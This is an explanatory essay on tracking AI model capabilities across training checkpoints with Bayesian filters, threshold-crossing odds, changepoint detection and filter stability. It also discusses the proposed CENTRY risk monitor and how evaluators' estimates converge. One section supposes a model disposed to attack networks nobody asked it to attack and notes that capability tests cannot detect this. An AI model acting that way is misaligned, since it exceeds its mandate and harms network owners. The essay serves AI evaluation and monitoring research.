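Suppose that before any test, Ana estimates checkpoint 1's score at 50 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the first three scores are 55, 51 and 57. She skips the predict step the first time because her starting estimate is already for checkpoint 1.

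| Checkpoint | Estimate before test | Standard deviation before test | Score | Gain | Estimate after test | Standard deviation after test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 4.00 | 55 | 0.80 | 54.0 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 2.05 | 51 | 0.51 | 52.5 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 1.75 | 57 | 0.43 | 54.4 | 1.32 |
| Long run | | 1.60 | | 0.39 | | 1.25 |

The last row does not depend on the scores. The variance settles where each test removes exactly as much uncertainty as each round of training adds. At that point M² = qM + qr, so

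M = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

With q = 1 and r = 4, M is 2.56, the gain is 0.39 and the variance after a test is 1.56 (a standard deviation of 1.25). If the model had stayed fixed, Ana's gain would have fallen to 0.05 and her standard deviation to 0.44 after twenty tests, and both would have kept falling towards zero. With drift, her standard deviation levels off at 1.25. A single score on its own has a standard deviation of 2, so including all the earlier tests only reduces her standard deviation from 2 to 1.25.

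In the long run, the newest score accounts for 39% of her estimate, the one before it for 24%, and the next two for 15% and 9%. A score's weight halves about every 1.4 checkpoints, and so does the weight of her starting estimate.

Longer tests improve Ana's estimate for the checkpoint she is testing. If she does a hundred times as many independent runs, r falls to 0.04 and her standard deviation after a test falls to 0.2. But when the next checkpoint arrives, the standard deviation rises to just over 1, the size of a typical training step, and stays there until she tests that checkpoint.

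Ana no longer needs the old scores. In *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, royf (2012) explains that the current belief contains everything from past observations that is relevant to the present state of the world. Commenter Richard Kennaway objected that the calculation requires knowing how the world changes and how it produces observations, while the learner has only the observations. royf agreed and replied that the designer builds this knowledge into the updating rule. So someone has to choose q and r for Ana's estimate, and another evaluator might choose differently.

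She can at least check her choice. If it is right, her predictions should miss the scores by about 2.6 points on average (the square root of M + r). If they regularly miss by 6, either training is changing the model more than she assumed or the test is noisier than she assumed. She does need the old scores for this check.

### A threshold that training may cross

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to know whether a model has crossed some line, such as being able to break into networks. Suppose each round of training has probability a of taking the model over the line, and the model never crosses back. Ana tests the new checkpoint and gets a clean result, with no sign of the capability. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a clean result, which is below 1 because a model that has crossed the line is less likely to produce one.

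Let o be her odds that the model had crossed by the previous checkpoint. Training raises these odds to (o + a)/(1 − a), because a share a of the probability on "not crossed" moves to "crossed". The clean result then multiplies them by L:

new odds = L(o + a)/(1 − a).

After many clean results the odds stop changing, so the new odds equal the old ones. Setting them equal gives o(1 − a) = Lo + La, and therefore

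o = La/(1 − a − L).

If a = 0.1 and L = 0.25, the odds settle at 0.025/0.65 = 0.038, a probability of about 3.7%. The table starts from Ana's original 20%, and the last column shows how the same clean results would change the estimate if the model never changed.

| Checkpoint | Before the test | After a clean result | After a clean result, with a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
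| 2 | 15.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 3.9% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 3.7% | 0.02% |
| Long run | 13.3% | 3.7% | 0% |

From then on, each round of training raises Ana's estimate to 13.3%, and each clean test brings it back to 3.7%. The remaining 3.7% is mostly the chance that the model crossed the line in the latest round and the test missed it, since earlier tests provide no evidence about that round.

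If a developer releases a model only when the probability is below 1%, no number of clean checkpoints will be enough with this test. Adding a second, independent test at each checkpoint would make release possible, because two clean results have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.0625, which lowers the floor to 0.7%.

The formula works only if L is less than 1 − a. If the test is so weak that a clean result has a ratio of 0.95, each clean result lowers the estimate by less than training raises it. Ana's estimate would then climb to 81% after 21 clean results and eventually approach 100%.

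The floor also depends on Ana being certain of a. If she isn't, a long clean record is evidence that crossings are rarer than she thought, so she should lower her value of a, which lowers the floor. How far she should lower it depends on how closely the next round of training resembles the earlier ones. A clean record from ten small rounds is much weaker evidence about a round that uses ten times the computing power than about another small round.

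Klumpp proves that a similar floor exists when the state can switch in both directions, and that more accurate signals lower it while more frequent switches raise it. Two-way switching is the better model if safety training can remove a capability, but it makes little difference to Ana's floor, which is 3.6% with a 10% chance of switching either way.

### Discounting, constant gain and changepoints

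Evaluators who don't want to specify a full model of training can use simpler rules, such as discounting old data. At each new checkpoint, Ana multiplies her old counts of passes and fails by some factor below 1 and then adds the new counts. This assumes that information goes out of date at a steady rate. In the earlier example, three checkpoints passed 30, 60 and 90 of their 100 runs. With a discount factor of one half, and leaving priors aside, Ana has 127.5 passes in 175 runs, or 73%. This is closer to checkpoint 3's 90% than the 60% she gets from pooling, but still 17 points too low. At 100 runs per checkpoint, her record never counts for more than 200 runs, which protects her from the false confidence that pooling produced.

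Another rule uses a constant gain, so the estimate always moves by the same share of the difference between the new score and the old estimate. Economists call this exponential smoothing. According to Klumpp, John Muth showed in 1960 that it gives the smallest forecast errors of any linear rule in a setting like the random-walk model. The Kalman filter becomes this rule once its gain settles to a constant.

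The gain doesn't need to be exact. With q = 1 and r = 4, any gain between 0.3 and 0.5 gives a typical error of at most 1.29 points, compared with 1.25 for the best gain. But a gain of 0.1 gives a typical error of 2.1 points, which is worse than using only the newest score.

Discounting and constant gain are equivalent when every test is the same size, but they weight a smaller test differently. Suppose Ana has been doing 100 runs per checkpoint with a discount factor of one half, and has time for only ten runs on the next one. Discounting moves her estimate 9% of the way to the new result. A constant gain of 0.5 moves it halfway, just as it would after 100 runs.

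Both rules lag behind a trend. If training adds 2 points at every checkpoint, an estimate updated with a constant gain of 0.39 stays 3.1 points too low. Ana can fix this by adding the expected growth in her predict step, if she knows what it is. The lag is probably the most serious weakness of the random-walk model for AI, since developers train new checkpoints to make them more capable. A constant gain also does badly when the AI model stops changing, because the estimate keeps responding to test noise. Its typical error stays at about 1 point, when it could be shrinking steadily.

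Klumpp's simulations suggest that simple updating rules can work well. In each period, a decision-maker guesses the next signal about a hidden state that sometimes switches, and earns a reward for a correct guess. With two possible states, the best exponential smoothing rule led to a different choice from Bayes' rule in less than 3% of periods, and the average rewards were almost the same. Most of the errors came when the Bayesian was also unsure, so they barely reduced the rewards.

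These results are about choices, but evaluators publish probabilities. Suppose Ana applies the smoothing rule to the threshold problem with a gain of 0.39, starting from 20%. After ten clean results her estimate is 0.14% and still falling towards zero, while the correct figure stays near 3.7%. Both numbers may lead to the same decision about release, but anyone who calculates expected losses from Ana's estimate will understate them by a factor of more than 25.

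Changepoint detection assumes that a quantity stays constant for a while and then jumps. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007), the best-known Bayesian version, tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability of a drop is called the hazard, and a constant hazard of 0.1 means one change every ten observations on average. The method calculates a probability for every possible run length and uses these probabilities as weights to average the corresponding predictions.

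Suppose a long record firmly establishes the model's level as 50 points, the hazard is 0.1, and the test noise still has a standard deviation of 2. If the model has changed, Ana's belief about its new level is a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

| New score | Probability of a change | Changepoint estimate | Estimate with a constant gain of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3% | 50.1 | 50.8 |
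| 56 | 62% | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| 60 | 99.97% | 59.6 | 53.9 |

The changepoint method barely changes the estimate when a test result differs slightly from it, but moves the estimate almost all the way to the result when the difference is large. After a real jump of 10 points, the changepoint estimate catches up in one test, while the constant-gain estimate is still nearly 4 points behind after two.

These advantages depend on changes being sudden. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) notes that the method assumes separate segments, each containing independent data from a single distribution. A model whose score rises by a point at every checkpoint has no such segments. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) describes another assumption, that each segment's parameters are drawn afresh, so observations from before the last change are irrelevant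 to predictions. This is doubtful for AI models, since a new checkpoint usually keeps most of the previous one's abilities. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) also notes that it is hard to make the predictions accurate enough when changes are very rare.

Ana works for the developer, so she knows when a new checkpoint arrives, but Ben may have to infer it. If he tests a service such as "deepseek-chat" every week, he could use changepoint detection to notice when the model changes but the name doesn't.

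### CENTRY and risk as a hidden state

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply hidden-state tracking directly to AI risk. They argue that risk changes throughout a system's life, so a one-time score from before deployment soon goes out of date. Their proposed monitor, CENTRY, uses only a deployed AI system's inputs and outputs to infer four hidden states. One captures the fast-changing interaction between the system and its surroundings. The other three change slowly and represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model.

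At each step, the monitor predicts the next interaction, measures how improbable the actual one was, re-estimates the hidden states and adjusts its parameters. It turns each slow state into a rating between 0 and 1, and a rating above a set limit triggers an intervention, such as blocking an unreliable data source or switching to a safer model. In the simplest case, with one hidden state moving in random steps, Banerjee and Raju's formula gives a long-run variance of 1.56 when q = 1 and r = 4, the same value as in Ana's filter.

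Banerjee and Raju illustrate the design with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The monitor assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant gives a confident answer with no source. The monitor rates the data risk at 0.977, far above its limit of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give another confident answer. It then predicts that the rating will drop to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities and the hidden-state estimates behind these ratings by hand, so the example shows how the parts fit together but doesn't test how well they work.

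CENTRY fits Ana's problem only loosely. Its monitor infers the hidden states from the record of interactions and its own past interventions, but doesn't take the model's version number as an input. If the developer swaps in a new checkpoint, the monitor has to detect this from changes in behaviour, whereas Ana can widen her uncertainty on the day the checkpoint arrives.

Banerjee and Raju state the assumptions behind each of their mathematical guarantees for the design, and some are demanding. Their limit on how long the monitor takes to detect a lasting rise in risk assumes that the monitor has the new pattern of drift and uses it correctly from the moment the rise begins. In practice, most of the effort goes into finding that pattern. The monitor can attribute risk to the data, the hardware or the model only if each affects behaviour in a distinguishable way, which is the identification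 condition again. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this condition can fail.

The CENTRY paper reports no experiments, and says that nobody has yet validated the framework on large-scale AI systems or benchmark datasets. The paper proposes several tests. One is to deliberately damage a single component, for instance by degrading the data or substituting a weaker model, and check that the matching rating rises while the others stay fairly stable. Others would measure false alarms and detection delays, and compare the monitor's interventions with doing nothing. Until someone runs such tests, there is no evidence that CENTRY's ratings follow the risk of any real system.

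## Does drift erase differences in starting beliefs?

In the random-walk model, where training moves a capability level by random steps, Ana's starting estimate lost half its weight about every 1.4 checkpoints. If Ben tracks the same AI model in the same way, his starting estimate loses weight at the same rate, and any difference between their estimates shrinks at that rate too. But the difference shrinks this way only for the parts of the AI model that the tests measure.

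### How the gap shrinks

Suppose Ana expects checkpoint 1 to score 54 points and Ben expects 50. They are equally certain, they see the same scores, and both use the Kalman filter, which moves an estimate towards each new score by a share K, the gain. If their estimates before a test are a and b, and the score is y, their estimates after it are

Ana: a + K(y − a) = (1 − K)a + Ky

Ben: b + K(y − b) = (1 − K)b + Ky.

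Subtracting one line from the other cancels the score and leaves

new gap = (1 − K) × old gap.

Each test removes the same share of the gap between evaluators' estimates, whatever the score. With a step variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the long-run gain is 0.39, so 61% of the gap remains after one checkpoint and about 8% (0.61⁵) after five.

Suppose instead that the model is fixed, and Ana and Ben start with the same variance as in the drifting case, 2.56. Their gain on the first test is again 0.39, but it falls as they become more certain. After n tests, the remaining share of the gap is 1/(1 + 0.64n), where 0.64 is 2.56 divided by the noise variance.

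| Tests | Gap left, drifting model | Gap left, fixed model | Standard deviation, drifting | Standard deviation, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 37% | 44% | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 8% | 24% | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 14% | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.005% | 7% | 1.25 | 0.43 |

van Handel (2008), in *Discrete Time Nonlinear Filters with Informative Observations Are Stable*, uses a fixed quantity like this one to show that the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/n. With drift it shrinks exponentially.

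A belief about a fixed model never goes out of date. Ana's starting belief counts for as much as about 1.6 tests, even after twenty real ones, so the real tests only gradually outweigh it. With drift, a belief about checkpoint 1 is a poor guide to checkpoint 20, so Ana gives the newest score much more weight. But the old scores go out of date too, so her whole record never counts for more than about 2.6 fresh tests, and her standard deviation stays at 1.25.

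Drift brings Ana's and Ben's estimates closer together but makes them less accurate. After twenty tests of a fixed model, their estimates would differ by 0.29 points, and each would typically be about 0.4 points from the truth. After twenty checkpoints of a drifting model, their estimates differ by 0.0002 points, and each is typically 1.25 points from the truth.

Larger training steps strengthen both effects. With a step variance of 4, less than 1% of the gap remains after five checkpoints, but the standard deviation is 1.57. With a step variance of 0.1, 45% of the gap remains and the standard deviation is 0.76. Sui, Pu and colleagues (2025) find a similar trade-off in *Hidden Markov Model Filtering with Equal Exit Probabilities*, where the state jumps between a few possible values. An observer who assumes more frequent jumps settles on a belief faster but ends up assigning less probability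 to the true state.

In this model, drift alone doesn't change the gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates. If they stop testing, training makes both of them less certain, but their estimates stay 4 points apart however long training continues.

The calculation also assumes that Ana and Ben start equally certain. Suppose they both expect 50, but Ana's standard deviation is 4 and Ben's is 0.5. If checkpoint 1 scores 60, Ana moves to 58 and Ben to 50.6, so a single test creates a gap of 7.4 points. This kind of gap also fades, because the difference in their variances shrinks at every test and their gains soon become almost the same.

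### The same effect on probabilities

When Ana and Ben estimate whether a fixed model has a capability, the gap between their log odds never changes, but drift can remove that gap. In the earlier threshold problem, each round of training has a 10% chance of taking the model past the threshold, and a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Ana starts at 20% for checkpoint 1 and Ben at 5%.

| Checkpoint | Ana after a clean result | Ben after a clean result | Gap in log odds | Gap in log odds, fixed model |
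|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 1.3% | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.0% | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.01 | 1.56 |

Ben's estimate rises after the second clean result because training has added more risk than the result rules out. Soon, almost all of each estimate comes from the latest rounds of training, and Ana and Ben agree on how much risk those rounds add.

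A run of passes narrows the gap much less. With a likelihood ratio of 8 for each pass, the gap in log odds falls from 1.56 to 1.38 and stays there, because both evaluators are soon almost certain that the model has crossed the line, and further training has no effect on a model that has already crossed it.

### Processes that forget their past

A filter is any procedure that alternates predicting and correcting, as Ana's does. Mathematicians call the general property filter stability: estimates from different starting beliefs converge as results arrive. The theorems usually compare someone with the right starting belief to someone with a wrong one, and require that the second person hasn't ruled out anything the first thinks possible. Van Handel describes two sources of stability: a process that becomes insensitive to where it started, and observations informative enough to make the starting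 belief obsolete.

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how little a process's next state depends on its current one. For any two current states, each possible next state has two probabilities, one from each current state. The overlap between the two current states is found by taking the smaller probability for each next state and adding these up. The coefficient is the smallest overlap for any pair of current states. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some pair of current states has no possible next state in common.

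Suppose each round of training has a 10% chance of adding a capability that the model lacks, and a 10% chance of removing one that it has. A model with the capability then has a 90% chance of having it after the next round and a 10% chance of lacking it. For a model without the capability, those chances are 10% and 90%. The smaller chance for each outcome is 10%, and adding these gives a coefficient of 0.2. Each round of training therefore multiplies the total variation distance between two evaluators' beliefs by at most 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8, even if nobody runs a test.

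A test can push the beliefs apart again. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give an example with three states in which a Bayesian update increases the expected distance by 24%. They prove that a test can multiply the expected distance by at most 2 − δ(Q), where δ(Q) is the Dobrushin coefficient of the test, calculated from the probabilities of its results in each state. If δ(T) is the coefficient for training, the distance shrinks exponentially on average whenever

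(1 − δ(T)) × (2 − δ(Q)) < 1.

With the network test's pass rates of 80% and 10%, δ(Q) is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The product is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, which is above 1, so the condition fails. It would hold if training switched the capability on or off more than about 21% of the time. If training did so more than 25% of the time, δ(T) would be more than one half and the condition would hold for any test.

The gap can close even when the condition fails. A perfect test would bring Ana and Ben into agreement immediately, but its coefficient of 0 makes the condition harder to meet. McDonald and Yüksel explain that their proof uses a loose bound that ignores how informative the test is. An older condition, mixing, covers the 10% example. In a model with finitely many states, mixing requires that the process can go from any state to any other in one step.

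The random walk has a Dobrushin coefficient of 0 because training steps from two very distant levels almost never lead to the same level. The convergence in that model therefore comes entirely from the tests. The same is probably true of most AI capabilities, because a new checkpoint usually builds on the previous one.

### A process can forget while its observers remember

A process is ergodic if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. Even when two people watch the same ergodic process, their estimates can keep depending on their starting beliefs. *Stability of Nonlinear Filters in Nonmixing Case* (Chigansky and Liptser, 2004) gives an example, which builds on earlier work by Thomas Kaijser.

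Suppose a wheel has positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a circle. At each step it either stays where it is or moves on by one position, with equal probability. Observers see only whether the position is odd or even. Every move changes odd to even or even to odd, so they always know when the wheel moved, but they never learn whether it started at 1 or at 3. If Ana thinks a start at 1 is 90% likely and Ben thinks a start at 3 is 90% likely, they will still be 80 percentage points apart after any number of steps.

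Without observations, Ana and Ben would soon agree, since each would give all four positions a probability of about 25%. They keep disagreeing because they have a perfect record of the moves. Van Handel notes that an ergodic process is enough for stability if the observations meet a mild condition. That condition would hold here if the odd-or-even reading were occasionally wrong. Ana and Ben would then gradually lose track of the moves, and the effect of their starting beliefs would fade.

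Chigansky and Liptser prove that a weaker version of mixing also guarantees stability, whatever the observations are. For an ergodic process with finitely many states, it is enough that one state can lead to every state in a single step, but the wheel has no such state.

### Tests that reveal the state

van Handel's own theorem makes no assumptions about how the hidden state changes. It could be fixed, drift or grow without limit. The theorem has three conditions on the tests:

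- Each result is a function of the state plus independent random noise.
- The function has an inverse that is uniformly continuous, so that nearby noise-free results always come from nearby states.
- The noise has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which is true of the bell curve.

The person with the wrong starting belief must also give nonzero probability to every set of result sequences that has nonzero probability under the right starting belief. Under these conditions, the expected distance between the two estimates goes to zero. This distance compares averages of smooth functions of the state, so it treats two very narrow beliefs centred on 54.000 and 54.001 as nearly the same. Van Handel proves that the estimates also converge in total variation, with probability 1, if training from nearby levels leads to nearly the same distribution of outcomes. The random-walk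 model meets all these conditions.

The proof starts from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, by which two people's predictions of future observations merge. Ana and Ben each predict the next score from their belief about the capability level, blurred by the same test noise. The Fourier condition makes this blurring reversible, so if their predictions merge, their beliefs about the noise-free score must merge too. Since the test function has an inverse, their beliefs about the level also merge. The last step is to show that they still agree after the next result.

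In this way, evaluators whose predictions converge can also come to agree about something hidden. This doesn't work in the earlier example of the published exercises, where two different states give the same results.

McDonald and Yüksel (2018), in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*, replace the invertible function with a more general condition, observability. Roughly, for any smooth question about the current state, some calculation on a finite number of upcoming results must have an average arbitrarily close to the answer, so a single test doesn't have to reveal everything. They prove that under this condition, Ana's and Ben's beliefs before each test merge. Their beliefs after each test also merge if a small change in the state always makes only a small change in the probabilities of the results.

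McDonald and Yüksel also use a local version of observability to cover a case in which a level rises without limit, by an average of 1 point per step. The test that measures the level is always off by 1 point, and is equally likely to read too high or too low. This case is closer to AI training than a process that keeps returning to the same few states.

### What no test measures

Suppose each checkpoint has a capability level and a disposition level, which measures how readily it attacks networks nobody asked it to attack. Ana's starting estimates are 4 points higher than Ben's for both levels. They run only capability tests, and they think neither level provides any information about the other.

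The gain for disposition is then zero, so every test multiplies the disposition gap by 1.

| Checkpoints tested | Capability gap | Disposition gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 4.00 |

If disposition drifts too, Ana and Ben become less and less certain about it. Their bell curves spread out and overlap more, but neither has learned anything, and their best estimates stay 4 points apart.

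van Handel's theorem doesn't apply here because one score cannot determine two separate levels. With a finite number of states, McDonald and Yüksel provide a check. List the states in rows, with the probability of every test result now, after one round of training, after two rounds, and so on, in columns. If there are as many linearly independent columns as states, the tests satisfy observability. Suppose checkpoints can be capable or incapable, and safe or unsafe, which makes four states. The safe and unsafe rows are identical for each capability, so there are at most two independent columns, and waiting for more rounds of training doesn't add any.

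The gap can still close if training pulls disposition towards a known target. For the Kalman filter, the condition is detectability, which requires any part of the state that the tests don't reveal to die away by itself. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering* (Kim, 2022) describes the role of detectability in proofs that the Kalman filter is stable, and proves a related result for some models with finitely many states. If each round of safety training moves disposition a fifth of the way to the developer's target, and Ana and Ben both know this, about a third of their gap remains after five rounds. But it is hard to see how they could know this without measuring disposition.

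Capability tests can affect the disposition gap if Ana and Ben think capability and disposition are linked. Suppose the model is fixed, and both think that each extra point of capability goes with an extra half point of disposition. Ana expected 4 points more capability than Ben, so whatever level the tests eventually establish, her disposition estimate falls by 2 points relative to his. If she started 4 points above Ben on disposition, the gap shrinks to 2 points and then stops changing. If she started 4 points below him, the same tests widen the gap to 6 points.

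A direct test of disposition would help much more, even if it were run rarely. Suppose disposition drifts as fast as capability and the test is equally noisy, but Ana and Ben run it only on every fifth checkpoint. By then they are so uncertain that the gain is 0.66, so each test removes about two thirds of the gap.

### Do both evaluators have the right dynamics?

The gap is multiplied by 1 − K at each test only if Ana and Ben use the same gain, but that gain need not be correct. If both ignore an upward trend in training, their estimates still converge, but they are too low. So their agreement isn't evidence that their shared assumptions about training are right.

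If evaluators make different assumptions about how the model changes, the stability theorems don't apply. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) distinguishes stability, which concerns a wrong starting belief with the correct dynamics, from robustness, which concerns wrong dynamics. A wrong starting belief is a single error that later results can gradually remove, whereas wrong dynamics add a new error at every checkpoint.

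González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, calculate how far these errors can build up when the evaluator understands the test correctly. Let ε be the largest total variation distance that one round of wrong dynamics can create between two people who start the round with the same belief. Let C be the largest share of an existing distance that survives a round of training and testing, on average. If C is below 1 and tests don't widen the distance on average, the long-run expected distance from the correct belief is at most

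ε/(1 − C).

With ε = 0.05 and C = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so errors of 5 percentage points per round could leave a lasting gap of up to 25 points. With C = 0.96, the formula gives 1.25, which is not a useful limit because the distance can never exceed 1. If Ana and Ben are both wrong in different ways, the distance between them can be as large as the sum of their two limits.

Tests can widen the distance between two evaluators' beliefs even when both beliefs are bell curves. González and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the mistaken evaluator's variance is at least as large as the correct one, so the risk is limited to evaluators who are both wrong and overconfident.

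*Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon* shows that small errors in the assumed dynamics don't build up into large errors in belief, for processes that move between finitely many states in continuous time and satisfy a mixing condition. As the assumed dynamics approach the true ones, the error in the belief goes to zero uniformly over time. The proof relies on the filter forgetting its past exponentially fast, which doesn't happen for a disposition that no test measures and that training doesn't pull towards a target. If Ana and Ben disagree by even 1 point per round about how training changes such a disposition, the gap between their estimates grows by 1 point at every checkpoint, without limit.

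## What if evaluators assume different rates of change?

Even when tests measure a capability directly, the gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates can last if they assume that training changes the model at different rates. They can start with the same estimate, see the same scores and still reach different estimates.

### Two gains and one set of scores

Suppose Ana still assumes that a round of training typically moves the capability level by about 1 point, which gives her a long-run gain of 0.39. Ben assumes a typical step of about 0.2 points, so his gain is 0.10. The level actually rises by exactly 1 point at every checkpoint.

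Neither of them has allowed for an upward trend, so both estimates fall behind. The lag stops growing once each correction is as large as the latest rise. An evaluator with gain K moves by K times the distance between the new score and the old estimate, so that distance has to settle at 1/K points. After the correction, the remaining lag is

1/K − 1 = (1 − K)/K,

which is 1.6 points for Ana and 9 points for Ben. The table leaves out test noise and starts both of them at the correct level, one round of training before checkpoint 1.

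| Checkpoints tested | Ana's lag | Ben's lag | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Long run | 1.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Test noise makes the gap vary by about 0.7 points but doesn't close it. Ben thinks the model hardly changes, so he treats old scores as still informative and is more confident than Ana. He reports a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with her 1.25, even though his estimate is 9 points too low.

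The difference in gain creates a lasting gap because the level has a trend. If training really moved the level at random, by steps of about 1 point in either direction, Ana's and Ben's estimates would typically be 1.7 points apart with the same two gains, but neither would stay above the other.

Ana and Ben could both add a trend to their predictions and still disagree about its size. If they use the same gain K and their assumed trends differ by d points per checkpoint, the gap between their estimates settles at d(1 − K)/K points, whatever the true trend is. With a gain of 0.39 and a difference of 1 point per checkpoint, they end up 1.6 points apart on the current checkpoint and 11.6 points apart on a forecast for ten checkpoints later. Much more precise tests, with a gain of 0.9, would cut the gap on the current checkpoint to 0.1 points, but the forecasts would still be 10.1 points apart.

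### Different chances of crossing a threshold

The same thing happens in the threshold problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a 20% estimate for checkpoint 1 and agree that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Ana thinks each round of training has a 10% chance of taking the model over the threshold, and Ben thinks the chance is 1%.

| Checkpoint | Ana after a clean result | Ben after a clean result | Gap in log odds |
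|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 1.8% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.71% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 0.36% | 2.37 |
| Long run | 3.7% | 0.34% | 2.43 |

When Ana and Ben agreed on the crossing rate but had different priors, clean results removed nearly all of the gap between them by the fifth checkpoint. Here they start with the same prior but assume different crossing rates, and the same results leave Ana's odds eleven times Ben's. If the developer's limit for release is 1%, Ben would approve the model after three clean checkpoints, but Ana would never approve it.

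Better tests lower both estimates but don't bring the odds closer together. With two independent tests per checkpoint, the long-run estimates are 0.74% and 0.07%, and the ratio of the odds is still about 11. Both estimates are now under the developer's limit, so Ana and Ben agree on the release.

### Learning the rate from forecast errors

Evaluators can notice when their assumed rate is wrong. In the first example, Ben expects the scores to differ from his predictions by about 2 points in either direction. They eventually come in 10 points above his predictions on average, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

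Ana's mistake is harder to see because her average miss is 2.6 points, about the size she expects. She can detect it from the direction of her misses, since about seven in eight scores are above her predictions, when she expects half. After ten such misses, their signed average is more than three standard deviations from zero.

Ana and Ben should therefore treat the rate as another unknown and give it a prior. If the rate is constant, their estimates of it will usually converge, as their estimates for an unchanging model did. Suppose Ana expects a rise of 1 point per checkpoint and Ben expects 0.2 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They estimate the rate by dividing the rise from the first score to the latest by the number of rounds of training in between. If each round of training adds a random step of about 1 point to the trend, and test noise is about 2 points, the gap between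 their estimates of the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after five checkpoints, 0.4 after ten and 0.2 after twenty.

This only works if neither evaluator is already certain of the rate, and if the errors stand out from the noise. Economists have studied a version of this problem in which people learn about an economy whose behaviour changes with their own expectations. *The Stability of Macroeconomic Systems with Bayesian Learners* (Bullard and Suda, 2008) describes work by Margaret Bray and Eugene Savin on learners who wrongly assume that the relationships they are estimating are fixed. Bray and Savin asked whether such learners would detect their mistake with standard statistical tests. In some cases, but not all, the economy settled down too quickly for them to notice.

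A crossing rate is much harder to learn than a trend in scores, because clean results provide little evidence about it. Suppose a model without the capability always gives a clean result, and a model with it gives one a quarter of the time. After a run of clean results, the next checkpoint has about a 90% chance of another if the crossing rate is 10%, and a 99% chance if the rate is 1%. Each clean checkpoint therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only 1.1. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two rates would need about 31 clean checkpoints to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the lower one. A single alarm multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 10, which cancels about 24 clean checkpoints, but by then the model probably has the capability.

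Learning also relies on the rate staying the same. Suppose the level rises by 0.5 points per round for ten rounds and then by 1.5 points per round for five, an average of 0.83 over all fifteen. Ana thinks the rate has changed and estimates it at 1.5 from the last five rounds, while Ben thinks it hasn't and uses the overall average of 0.83. Ben can reasonably dismiss the speed-up as noise, because Ana's estimate has a typical error of about 0.7 points, as large as the difference between the two averages.

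Ana and Ben now disagree about the model's rate of improvement rather than its level. To estimate the rate, they have to choose how many rounds to average, much as estimating the level requires choosing a gain. The right number of rounds depends on how often the rate changes. They could try to learn that too, but fifteen checkpoints contain at most one or two changes of rate.

### How people judge change

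People may not make full use of a rate of change even when someone tells them what it is. Cade Massey and George Wu tested this in experiments published in 2005. Participants watched a series of red and blue draws from a source that could permanently switch from favouring red to favouring blue. They knew the chance of a switch at each draw and how strongly each colour suggested that the source favoured red or blue. After each draw, they stated the probability that the switch had happened, which is the same kind of problem as Ana's threshold.

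Participants overreacted when switches were rare and each draw was weak evidence, and underreacted when switches were common and each draw was strong evidence. Massey and Wu attribute this to what they call system neglect, in which people attend mainly to the signals and too little to the process that produces them. If evaluators do the same, those who assume a 1% crossing rate and those who assume 10% will give estimates closer together than their assumptions justify. They would raise too many false alarms about a slowly changing model and respond too late to a quickly changing one.

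Economic forecasters predict the same figures month after month from largely the same public statistics, so their forecasts offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann (2010) studied forecasts of US growth and inflation made up to two years ahead. The forecasters disagreed most at the longest horizons, where private information is of little use, and those who were more optimistic than their colleagues tended to remain so. Patton and Timmermann concluded that differences in information could not explain this pattern, and attributed it to differences in the forecasters' priors or models.

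Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2008) divided forecasters' disagreement about growth in several industrial countries into differences in initial beliefs, in the weights placed on those beliefs, and in interpretations of the same news. Initial beliefs explained most of the disagreement at long horizons, and interpretation became more important as the target date approached. The weights, which correspond to Ana's and Ben's gains, played only a small part. This suggests that the trends evaluators assume deserve more attention than how quickly they respond to each result. But growth forecasters have decades of quarterly figures for the same economy, while the record for AI models covers only a few years.

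### METR's doubling times

METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

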